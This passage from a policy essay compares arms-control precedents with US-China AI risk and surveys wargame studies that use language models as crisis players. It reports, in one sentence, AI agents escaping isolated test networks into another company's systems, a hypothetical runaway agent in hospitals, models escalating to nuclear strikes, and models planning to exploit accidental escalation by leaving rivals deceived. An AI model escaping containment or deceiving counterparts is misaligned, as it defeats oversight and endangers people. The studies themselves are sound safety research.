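The pace of change in AI is a serious problem for any detailed treaty. The SALT I negotiations took two and a half years. If Chinese models keep trailing American ones by about seven months, then in talks of that length they would match the American models that existed at the start with almost two years of negotiation left. Limits tied to particular models would be out of date before anyone signed them. The Chernobyl convention is a more hopeful precedent because it took only five months, and a duty to report accidents does not go out of date when models improve.

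People knew what an atomic bomb did because they had seen Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that governments may have to make decisions about a new technology before they see any such demonstration. The use of a nuclear weapon is also impossible to miss, which helps sustain the taboo against it. An AI-driven attack can pass for ordinary crime or a software fault, and a country that suffers one may prefer to keep quiet. Rules against certain uses of AI will be hard to uphold if nobody can tell when someone has broken them.

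Zaidi and Dafoe mention another difference between nuclear weapons and AI that Kissinger and Allison leave out. Once a country can destroy its enemy even after suffering a first strike, more warheads add little, which made it easier to stop building them. AI has no obvious equivalent. A government that is ahead can always hope the next model will bring a further advantage, so it has less reason to stop.

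The last difference may help. A nuclear bomb has no aims of its own, so the main danger in nuclear strategy is the rival who might use it. With AI, part of the danger is loss of control. The essay *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control* describes the weapons that negotiators would try to control as developing "a mind of their own". Two governments that fear this share a problem, as the superpowers did with accidental launches and stolen warheads. According to Kissinger and Allison, the superpowers told each other how they guarded against both dangers even while they aimed missiles at each other's cities.

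The agreements about shared dangers have also lasted better. The ABM, INF and New START treaties, which limited the weapons each side could have, are no longer in force. The hotline, the Accidents Agreement, the Incidents at Sea agreement and the Chernobyl convention still are. They may have survived partly because they require so little, and none of them slowed the arms race. They are still the better precedent for an accident like the one in the hospital case, because Beijing's problem on that Sunday is that it has no truthful explanation it can check.

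## What biological weapons, gene research, cyber-attacks and military hotlines show

Germs and hacking tools are more like AI models than missiles are, because they are easy to copy and hide, and much of the expertise lies outside government. Hotlines between Washington and Beijing are relevant because the two governments would have to talk to each other during an AI crisis.

### A ban without inspectors

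In November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence, without asking for anything in return. American commanders had little use for weapons that depended on the wind and took days to work, and nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. Nixon's advisers also worried that poorer countries would learn from American research a cheap way to kill on a large scale. For the same reason, the United States or China could withhold an AI model that is good at designing pathogens, whatever the other did.

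The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, make or store germs and toxins in types or amounts that have no peaceful justification. The ban depends on purpose because a vaccine laboratory may grow the same bacteria as a weapons laboratory. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States accepted these terms because it had already given up its own biological weapons and thought such weapons would add little to Soviet nuclear power.

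The Soviet biological weapons programme continued after Moscow signed the Biological Weapons Convention, as Taipei Times (2024) recalls in a warning about AI and engineered pathogens. In the mid-1970s the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as civilian, and the programme eventually grew to employ tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's claim to have ended the American programme. The United States had destroyed its stocks, but it had given Moscow no good way to check.

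In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged Nixon to renounce biological weapons, found that story plausible for years. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the deaths. Meselson's team then went to the city and traced where the victims had been in the days before they fell ill. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

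An accident in a secret AI project would give a government the same reason to lie that the Soviet Union had after Sverdlovsk, when an honest report would have meant admitting that it had broken a treaty. The American company in the hospital case was running a lawful test, so reporting the accident honestly would be embarrassing but not much worse. A ban on some kinds of AI development could therefore make governments less willing to report accidents, unless inspectors were likely to find the project anyway.

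Almost every country has joined the convention, no government openly defends having biological weapons, and a later American president who wanted them back would have to break a treaty. But the convention worked mainly on governments that did not much want the weapons. The Soviet Union, Iraq and South Africa all ran secret programmes after signing. Defectors began revealing the size of the Soviet programme to the West in 1989.

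Negotiators spent six years trying to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, until the United States rejected their draft in 2001. The Bush administration argued that inspectors would miss cheaters while exposing American biodefence work and company secrets. An AI company could raise the same objection to inspectors in its data centres.

### Scientists who paused first

Biologists learned in the early 1970s how to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in some animals, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment.

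In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses. No one had yet come to harm. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

About 150 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed to resume most of the paused gene research, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged more dangerous. Riskier experiments needed sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few experiments stayed off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of such research, turned these ideas into rules for its grant holders in 1976. It relaxed the rules within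 a few years, as the danger began to look smaller than scientists had feared.

The pause was easy to organise because few laboratories could do the experiments, and some of the people who ran them had signed the letter. Public money paid for most of the research, so the NIH could later enforce its rules by withholding grants. Almost nobody had a product to sell, and Genentech, the first company built on the technique, did not open until 1976. Scientists also had reason to fear that politicians would step in if scientists did not act themselves. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the work at Harvard and MIT for several months.

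The weakened bacteria mattered too, because they let scientists continue their research more safely. Isolated test networks are meant to let researchers test AI agents more safely, but OpenAI's agents got out of theirs and got into Hugging Face's systems.

Soviet scientists attended Asilomar, where the organisers had left biological weapons off the agenda. The Soviet government was then building Biopreparat, a secret military programme that later used the new genetic techniques. The scientists' restraint was real, but it had no effect on that programme.

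AI companies are in a much weaker position to pause first. In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed it, but most of them did not run the laboratories that would have had to pause, and no leading company stopped. Thorbecke's *AI armageddon looks different from China* reports that the more recent statement in favour of pacing AI has over a thousand signatories, many from the leading companies, but still calls the slogan hollow.

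The biologists of 1974 also broadly agreed on what worried them. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, writes that Chinese companies and officials, unlike American AI leaders, think rapid AI self-improvement is still far off. Many Chinese companies are trying to move faster, while regulators worry more about deepfakes, chatbots that harm children and anything that might set off mass protest. For now, a pause that depends on shared alarm is unlikely to include these companies and regulators.

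The companies could more easily copy the narrow pause that Berg's letter requested. For example, they could agree to postpone tests like the one in the hospital case until they had better ways to contain the agents. That would delay a few tests without making any company fall behind the others. A general pause in training would set each company back far more, and the companies face pressure from investors as well as from competitors in China.

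Castro (2025), in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, points out that gene research never came under one global treaty. Countries made their own rules, and he expects the same for AI. National rules can still be strict. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of embryos that became twin girls, researchers in China and abroad condemned him, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. But the sentence came after the twins were born, and the court could punish him only because he was within its jurisdiction.

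### The 2015 pledge against cyber-theft

In September 2015 Obama announced an understanding with Xi Jinping about hacking. According to The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a competitive advantage. The two governments could still hack each other for military or political secrets. Obama maintained that the United States did not steal for commercial gain, so by his account the promise required no change from Washington. Beijing had a strong reason to agree because American officials were preparing sanctions.

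Along with the pledge, each government promised timely answers when the other asked for help with malicious cyber activity. Ministers would meet twice a year to review those answers, with a hotline for disputes about them. CFR's *Top Five Cyber Policy Developments 2015* reports that by December officials had agreed on how to make such requests and planned joint exercises for the following spring. The ministers' talks took a new form in 2017 and then lapsed.

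Intrusions did fall. The security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. Its report *Redline Drawn* (2016) counts 262 networks that these groups broke into from early 2013 to mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. FireEye recorded more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) cites security executives and government advisers who thought China was keeping its promise.

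The decline in hacking began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met, so it is hard to credit their pledge for it. FireEye saw another drop just before Xi's visit, but thought it might have been meant to avoid bad publicity. A Lawfare post describes the same data as showing a steady decline before the agreement and a sharp drop in theft after it. By late 2015 there was much less hacking left to stop, so the pledge could have had only a limited effect on the total.

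American pressure fits the timing of the decline in Chinese cyberattacks better. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with commercial espionage, its first such charges against employees of a foreign government. Former Obama officials credit the decline to the charges, diplomacy and the threat of sanctions, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*. But Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and punishing officials who used state resources for private profit, which would have stopped some army hackers from working on the side. The American pressure and Xi's measures came at about the same time, and FireEye did not try to separate their effects.

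The decline may have been smaller than it appeared. The Cipher Brief's *The U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* notes that hackers may simply have become harder to detect. FireEye could see only part of the world's networks, depending on who its customers were, and it found that one group had switched to stealthier tools after a report exposed its old ones. It also found 13 groups still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the pledge. According to The Hill's *China's anti-hacking pledge put to the test*, most experts thought the agreement had contributed to the decline but did not know how much.

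Three years later the results were still mixed. *Foreign Economic Espionage in Cyberspace* (2018), from the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, found that Chinese hacking continued, but at lower volumes than before the pledge. Most of the detected operations against private companies targeted defence contractors or technology firms that served government and business networks. *CSIS' Lewis* (Mitchell, 2018) reports that James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said in July 2018 that most people thought the agreement was holding, but that the trade war could end it.

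In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with hacking companies that store and manage other firms' data. The companies' clients, in at least a dozen countries, included banks, manufacturers and mining companies. The men allegedly worked with China's Ministry of State Security. *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers* describes the hacking as a violation of China's 2015 promise. No court has tested the charges, but so many commercial victims are hard to explain as ordinary military spying.

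The agreement's wording made violations difficult to prove. FireEye found groups interested in navigation software, which could help a navy or a manufacturer, and nobody could tell which without knowing who used the files. CNAS's *Careful what you wish for* (2018), published months before the charges, saw little evidence of blatant violations of its terms. The paper suggested that the word "knowingly" had encouraged China to use hackers whose links to the state it could deny. A promise not to "knowingly" release dangerous AI agents would have the same weakness, since a government could blame a contractor or the agent.

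Australia reached a similar agreement with China in 2017, with similar results. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, quoted in The Strategist's *Hacking for ca$h*, concluded that China had become more skilful and selective, to the point where Western governments were no longer angry enough to act. Segal's *Is China Still Stealing Western Intellectual Property?* also describes a downturn followed by new methods. On this evidence, the Chinese government held back because of the likely penalties, not from a sense of responsibility, and its restraint lasted about as long as the pressure did. The Cipher Brief saw no sign that it had come to regard private companies as improper targets.

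Private monitoring is the part of the 2015 arrangement most useful for AI. Neither government had to open its networks to inspectors, because security companies were already watching their customers' systems. The Lawfare post argues that data from these companies encourage compliance by letting a government get credit for keeping its word. Companies could track attacks by AI agents in much the same way, but they would have more trouble identifying who sent the agents, since anyone can run an open-weight model.

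### Calls that nobody answered

The American and Chinese presidents have had a direct line since 1998. In May 1999, during NATO's war with Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Washington said its intelligence officers had used bad maps and mistaken the embassy for a Yugoslav military office. Clinton tried to call Jiang Zemin, who did not speak to him for about a week. The United States apologised and paid compensation, but many people in China still believe the attack was deliberate. The bombing is the closest historical parallel to the hospital case, and it suggests that a true explanation may not be believed even when it comes quickly from the president.

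On 1 April 2001, an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed without permission at a Chinese military airfield. American diplomats and commanders called their Chinese contacts for hours and got no answer. Each government blamed the other's pilot. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days, until Washington said in a letter that it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and the unauthorised landing.

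The two armed forces later added more ways to talk. A telephone line between the defence ministries opened in 2008, and in 2014 the ministries signed agreements on encounters at sea and on giving notice of major military activities. They added rules for encounters in the air and for crisis communications in September 2015, according to both the White House and the Chinese foreign ministry's *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015).

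These contacts have sometimes helped. In October 2020 American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an attack before the presidential election. General Mark Milley, the top American officer, called his Chinese counterpart to say none was coming, and called again in January 2021 after a mob stormed the Capitol. Nobody knows whether China had been close to acting. The two men had known each other for years, which probably made Milley easier to believe.

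Beijing has also cut off contact on purpose. After Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled talks between regional commanders, talks on defence policy and meetings on safety at sea. It also suspended cooperation on climate change and drugs. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. The Chinese defence ministry refused and later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for talking. The two presidents agreed to restore military talks in November 2023, and the top officers spoke the following month.

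Washington sees a hotline as a safety device that should work best when relations are worst. Chinese officials tend to think that accidents happen because American ships and aircraft patrol close to China, and that a reliable telephone line makes it safer for the Americans to continue. Li Shangfu, then the defence minister, said in 2023 that the best way to prevent accidents was for other countries' forces to stay away from China's waters and airspace. If fear of an accident discourages patrols, China weakens that deterrent by answering the phone.

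Beijing also treats contact as something the other side has to earn. Cancelling talks is a safer way to show anger than sending ships, and Washington usually has to offer something to get the talks back. Li refused to meet Austin in June 2023 while under American sanctions. The suspicion extends beyond the armed forces, since Sullivan describes the Chinese as "inherently skeptical of US risk-reduction proposals".

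Some of the silence may be less calculated. A Chinese general cannot easily discuss a crisis with a foreigner before the party leadership has decided what happened and what to say. That may explain the silence in the first hours of the 2001 crisis at least as well as any plan to pressure Washington. An AI incident would pose the same problem, because officials would know very little at first and a wrong early answer could end their careers.

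China would probably gain less leverage from ignoring a call about an AI incident than from ignoring one about a military incident. When it doesn't answer a call about a spy plane, the pressure falls mostly on the United States, whereas a runaway AI agent could keep operating in Chinese hospitals while the call went unanswered. China would therefore have more reason to answer, at least until it decided that the attack was deliberate. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) describes the new AI incident channel as little more, for now, than an open line between the US Treasury secretary and a Chinese vice-premier. Because the channel runs outside the military, it may survive a freeze in military contacts, but Beijing suspended civilian cooperation too in 2022.

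### AI as a pathogen

Yang thinks a hotline modelled on the one between Washington and Moscow would address only part of the problem, because AI spreads through ordinary software use. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many models, Chinese models went from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. They handle about two-thirds of the traffic in poorer countries. Yang would rather have an early-warning system like those health officials use to watch for disease.

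The main rules for reporting outbreaks are the International Health Regulations. Governments rewrote them in 2005, after China had hidden the spread of SARS, a deadly lung disease, for months. The current version asks a government four questions about an outbreak:

- Is its effect on public health serious?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
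- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of that assessment. The WHO can also ask the government to confirm news reports or tips from doctors.

A similar test would suit AI incidents because it would apply before anyone knew the cause, as the Chernobyl convention does. The test might be whether an AI system had caused serious harm, done something its operators did not expect, or reached networks in another country. In the hospital case, the company could probably have said on Saturday that the system had done something unexpected, and it might have been able to tell from its own traffic records whether the system had reached another country's networks.

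The regulations had their hardest test in Wuhan. On 31 December 2019 the WHO learned from a notice on the city health commission's website of a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases. It asked China for details on 1 January and received them on 3 January, though the regulations call for a first reply within 24 hours. Police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues in a private chat. Chinese laboratories sequenced the virus in the first days of January, but the genome was not public until a team in Shanghai released it without official permission on 11 January. Chinese officials confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people.

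In 2015 the United States and China had promised to speed up full implementation of these same regulations, but the promise did not help much when Wuhan officials had to decide whether to report bad news to their superiors. There were weaknesses outside China too. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, and an independent panel later judged that it could have done so a week earlier. The panel also criticised the many governments that waited through February to see what would happen.

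Countries that report outbreaks quickly can suffer for it. In November 2021 scientists in South Africa identified the omicron variant of the coronavirus and told the world within days. Dozens of governments responded by banning travellers from southern Africa. Countries that demand accountability can suffer too. After Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of the pandemic in 2020, China put heavy tariffs on Australian barley and wine. The International Health Regulations have no penalty for late reporting, so a government that expects bans and blame may do better to wait.

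AI incidents would be harder to monitor than disease outbreaks. Patients turn up in hospitals abroad even if the first country admits nothing, and any good laboratory can identify the virus. A company attacked by an AI agent may never find out that an agent was involved. A detailed public report could also teach criminals how to repeat the attack, which is a smaller problem with most outbreaks. Unlike a natural virus, an AI agent can usually be traced to a company and a country that could be liable.

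Reporting between experts may work better than reporting between governments. Castro wants researchers in both countries to share records of AI failures through technical channels and to test models together for ways they could be misused. Thorbecke describes a small success of this kind in September 2026. Security researchers in California used AI tools to find a flaw that let them take over accounts on WeChat, which more than a billion people use. They told its owner, Tencent, whose engineers quickly fixed the flaw.

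The WeChat researchers found the flaw before anyone used it to do harm, so nobody had to admit fault and Tencent had good reason to respond. Companies can get used to reporting and responding to such near misses without waiting for a summit. After a serious attack, lawyers and intelligence officers would take over, and the two governments would again have to decide whether to use the hotline.

| Case | Conditions | Outcome |
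|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, from 1969 | Washington no longer wanted them; peaceful research looks similar; no inspectors | American stocks destroyed and almost every country in the treaty, but a huge secret Soviet programme |
| Gene research, 1974–76 | Few laboratories; public funding; shared worry; a short, narrow pause | Researchers complied and official rules followed; secret weapons work continued |
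| Cyber-theft pledge, 2015 | Threat of sanctions; private companies tracking intrusions; vague wording | Fewer detected intrusions, mostly before the pledge; American charges of violation in 2018 |
| US-China military hotlines, from 1998 | Disputes over patrols and Taiwan; Chinese officers need political approval to talk | Some useful calls, but silence in 2001 and 2023 and cancelled talks in 2022 |
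| International Health Regulations, from 2005 | Clear 24-hour rule; no penalty for delay; travel bans for countries that report | Slow and incomplete early information about COVID-19 |

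## What simulated crises show

Researchers can repeat a simulated crisis, or wargame, as often as they like, which is impossible with a real crisis. They give players a scenario, a role and a list of options, change one condition at a time, and record what the players choose.

A simulation cannot show how likely a war is, because its designers start the crisis themselves. In the hospital case, a simulation could help estimate the last of the four probabilities, the chance of retaliation, but not how often AI agents will break into hospitals.

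Many recent experiments use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, as players in simulated crises. Researchers studying a model as an adviser only have to show what it recommends. If the model stands in for a president, they also have to show that it chooses as a president would, which is much harder.

### Language models as players

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran an early and influential experiment, described in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each game, a single language model controlled eight imaginary countries for 14 days. Each country chose daily from 27 actions, ranging from negotiations to a nuclear attack. The games began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident. Five models each played ten games from each starting point, for a total of 150.

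The researchers gave each country an escalation score. A peaceful step subtracted 2 points, while posturing added 4, non-violent escalation 12, violence 28 and a nuclear attack 60. Every model escalated at first, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the two weeks. In games that began without an incident, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. All the models also built up their armed forces, although they could have disarmed.

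GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in 0.1% to 0.2% of their actions. The fifth model, GPT-4-Base, had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, and it launched about 20 nuclear attacks per game. One reason it gave was "We have it! Let's use it." No company would sell this version as an adviser, but Rivera and colleagues point out that users can undo safety training fairly easily.

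The choice of model mattered more than the starting event. GPT-4 and Llama 2 had higher average scores in games that began with a cyberattack than in games that began peacefully, while the other three models had lower ones. A low average can also be misleading. Llama 2's was low mainly because it took few actions, but violent actions made up a larger share of its total than of GPT-3.5's.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three newer models against each other: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, the models led two invented nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had more warheads and the other had a much larger army. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The seven scenarios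 included a test of alliances, a race for minerals and a feared first strike.

On each turn, both models assessed the opponent, forecast its next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's current choice. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only verbal descriptions, not the scores.

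In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level of a limited nuclear strike or went beyond it. Payne counts all of these as nuclear use. Two of the higher levels are threats, however, so the figure may overstate how often anyone fired a weapon. The results differed a good deal between models:

| Model | Games at or above a limited nuclear strike | Games at or above a threat to destroy cities | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
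|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Models launched all-out nuclear attacks three times. Gemini chose to do so once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less severe move, and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight concessions, not even a symbolic one. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

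The rules explain part of this. The side that escalated further usually gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. A player that made concessions gave up territory and got little in return. In one scenario, both players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive, and the text of another included the line "all options must be considered". But the rules cannot explain everything, because in the alliance scenario two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini soon threatened cities.

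The accident rule is the part of Payne's games closest to the hospital case. A move at the level of nuclear signalling or above had a 5% to 15% chance of coming out one to three steps higher than the player intended, and only that player knew it was an accident. The players could have explained this in their public statements, but Payne quotes several turns in which a model planned to exploit the confusion instead. In one, Gemini wrote that it would take advantage of seeming reckless to its opponent. These are single examples, but they suggest a possible problem for an incident channel, because the side that caused an accident may see some benefit in leaving its rival unsure whether it was deliberate.

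### What changes a model's choices

GPT-5.2 would have looked safe if it had been tested only in games without a deadline. In those games, its most escalatory move was typically to deploy nuclear weapons near the front, and it never went beyond a limited strike. When it had a deadline, it reached at least a limited strike in every game.

The deadline may not have been the only cause. In several of the scenarios with deadlines, players were also told that defeat meant destruction, and Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the two effects. The sample is also small. GPT-5.2 won none of its four games without a deadline and six of its eight games with one. If deadlines made no difference, a split this lopsided, in either direction, would occur about 6% of the time. Three of the four losses without a deadline were to Claude, the strongest player in those games. The change in how far GPT-5.2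 escalated is better evidence of the deadline's effect than its wins.

Small changes to the instructions can matter as much. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran part of the eight-country game with Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. Telling the model to write private thoughts about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57%. It also stopped using nuclear weapons, which it had used about six times in ten games without that instruction. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, cut the score by up to 48%.

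Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to keep such models out of national security work are premature, but their results could also support more caution. If fewer than 50 extra words can make a model's advice less escalatory, a hawkish official can probably make it more escalatory with about as many. The experiment also did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored very well.

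Models also give different advice to different countries. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models from the United States, Europe and China. The researchers came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and Scale AI, a company that works on military decision systems for the American government. Experts wrote 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. The researchers varied the countries' names to turn these into 66,473 multiple-choice questions. They measured escalation mainly by how often a model recommended force, weighting each scenario equally.

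When the only choices were to use force or hold back, Alibaba's Qwen2, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest Llama 3.1 model recommended force most often. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the most cautious. The first three models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but no model recommended it that often to China, Russia or India. The pattern mostly held when the researchers looked only at scenarios common to all five countries. So if American and Chinese officials asked the same model about the same dispute, it would be more likely to recommend force to the Americans.

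The available options also mattered. When Jensen and colleagues added a threat of force as a middle option, Gemini mostly chose it. The results on cooperation were more encouraging. Every model advised each of the five countries to join, keep or enforce agreements more than 75% of the time. But a model's advice on signing a trade deal doesn't show how it would respond to a cyber-attack on a hospital.

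Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, two of the CSIS researchers used this work to make a case about Chinese models in particular. Their CSIS article, *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, also reported a follow-up study of seven American and Chinese models in nuclear crises. DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons more than 10% of the time, and both DeepSeek and Qwen recommended nuclear threats about 20% of the time. The team had submitted that study to a conference, so other experts may not have checked it yet. The focus on China also goes further than the earlier results support. According to the article, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro were about as escalatory as Qwen2 in the conventional crises, and DeepSeek ranked below all three.

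### People as players

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compares how 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and three models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, handled the same simulated US-China crisis. The players advised an American president while small Chinese militia vessels surrounded an aircraft carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. In the first move, they set the rules for using a new AI weapon. The weapon then misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and in the second move they planned a response to Beijing's reaction. They chose from 21 actions across the two moves.

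The experts' choices were influenced by whether China reacted to the misfire by escalating or by trying to keep things as they were. The weapon's accuracy and its crew's training had no significant effect. Of the teams that took de-escalatory steps in the first move, about 65% took aggressive ones in the second, compared with 94% of the teams that had started aggressively. For GPT-4o, the figures were 86% and 100%.

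The models' choices only partly matched the experts'. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as people did. GPT-4 did so for ten and GPT-4o for nine, so the better models were less like people on this measure. When the researchers added the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at Chinese vessels. It may have given more weight to the top priority, protecting American lives.

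Lamparth and colleagues also had the models write discussions among the members of a team. The simulated members hardly ever disagreed, and describing them all as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the team's choices. If such extreme descriptions make so little difference, asking a model to play Xi Jinping will not reveal much about Xi. Newer models may do better, but researchers would have to show this before using them to predict a particular leader's decisions.

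Wargames at RAND in the 1950s produced a similar result. Emery's study of them, cited by Lamparth and colleagues, found that computer models played more "rationally" than people but used more nuclear weapons. Emery's explanation is that people in a realistic game feel the weight of a decision, while computer models leave out consequences that are hard to quantify. That would help explain Payne's results too.

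Other games concern the AI race itself. In Intelligence Rising, which researchers began developing in 2018, players act for governments and AI companies as the technology advances. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) described an early version after 30 events. Its designers hoped role-play would show plausible futures and when decisions matter most. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) collected lessons from people who had run 43 games. Recurring themes included international agreements, doubts about whether they would last, and sudden crises that changed the course of AI development.

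These games suggest that rivals in a race can reach agreements but struggle to keep them. They are weak evidence of how often real governments would cooperate, because the lessons come from the facilitators' impressions. One purpose of the game is to raise awareness of catastrophic AI risks, so players are almost certain to notice the danger. The designers also changed the format from free role-play in 2019 to an online game in 2020, so the sessions are not repeated runs of one experiment.

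### From a game to a real decision

None of these experiments is large enough to show that a system is safe. GPT-4 used no nuclear weapons in 30 games, but a model that used them in one game out of ten, on average, would still have about a 4% chance of playing 30 games without using them. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one game in 1,000, a tester would need about 3,000 games without a nuclear attack. Running that many games is feasible with a language model, but the result would apply only to the scenarios and instructions tested.

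Experiments with people are much harder. Suppose researchers wanted to know whether an incident channel would prevent retaliation in the hospital case. If half the teams retaliated without the channel and a quarter did so with it, the researchers would need about 116 games, 58 with the channel and 58 without, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Lamparth and colleagues had 48 teams playing against a scripted China. A convincing experiment would also need Chinese officials or experts to play China, because the players in the Taiwan Strait game leaned towards an American point of view.

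Players know that nobody will die, so some may try a bold move out of curiosity. Others may play safe because colleagues are watching. Rivera and colleagues did not tell their models that they were in a simulation, but naming the countries after colours was a fairly strong hint. Even so, a game can reveal gaps in a plan. A team that cannot decide whom to call during a game would probably not do better in a real crisis.

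The biggest difference between these experiments and likely military use is that the models made decisions instead of giving advice. In the eight-country game they acted without human approval, while armed forces are more likely to use a model to summarise reports or suggest options. Rivera and colleagues worry that busy officials may come to accept such suggestions with little thought, so that the model in effect decides. The two presidents' 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons would not rule this out, since a human would still give the order. However, none of these experiments tested whether officials follow a model's advice.

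### Testing military AI for escalation bias

The CSIS article proposes that both governments test any AI system before it helps with nuclear, military or crisis decisions. The tests would assess whether the system tends to escalate, treats countries differently, makes false statements under uncertainty or is vulnerable to manipulative prompts, and whether people keep real control. Neither government would have to share a model or classified data.

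A government has good reason to test its AI advisers whatever its rival does, because an adviser that gives reckless advice under a deadline endangers its own side first. Testing is therefore easier to start than a limit on AI development, and the two governments do not need a summit to begin.

Deciding what counts as a pass is harder. Jensen and colleagues stress that their questions have no correct answers, and force may sometimes be justified. A test that rewarded the least forceful answer might select a model like GPT-5.2, which, when it had no deadline, was so predictably restrained that its opponents took advantage of it. A better test would check whether a model's advice changes for reasons that are hard to defend. Testers could swap the names of two countries in similar positions, shorten the deadline or reword the question. Washington and Beijing would not need to agree on when force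 is right to set fairly strict limits on such changes.

The tests would have to cover the finished system, with the instructions, settings and language that officers would use. Jensen and colleagues tested only in English, so their results are weak evidence of how a Chinese staff officer's system would behave in Chinese. Developers replace models every few months, so a pass would soon be out of date. If developers knew the questions, they could also train a model to answer them well without making it safer. Jensen and colleagues kept their full set of questions private partly for this reason. The two governments could share their methods and each keep its own questions secret.

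Sharing results would be harder than sharing methods, because neither government could easily check the other's claims and a truthful report could put the government that made it at a disadvantage. In Payne's games, opponents escalated against GPT-5.2 because its past restraint led them to predict more of it. A general might not want the rival government to know that his system usually recommends waiting. The two governments could still tell each other what kinds of failure they had found, much as the United States and the Soviet Union shared information about their safeguards against accidental launches.

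Testing the model alone would also not show how officials respond to its advice. An exercise could give officials advice from the real system, include a confident recommendation to retaliate based on weak evidence, and count how many of them asked for another day to decide.

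## AI incidents of 2025 and 2026

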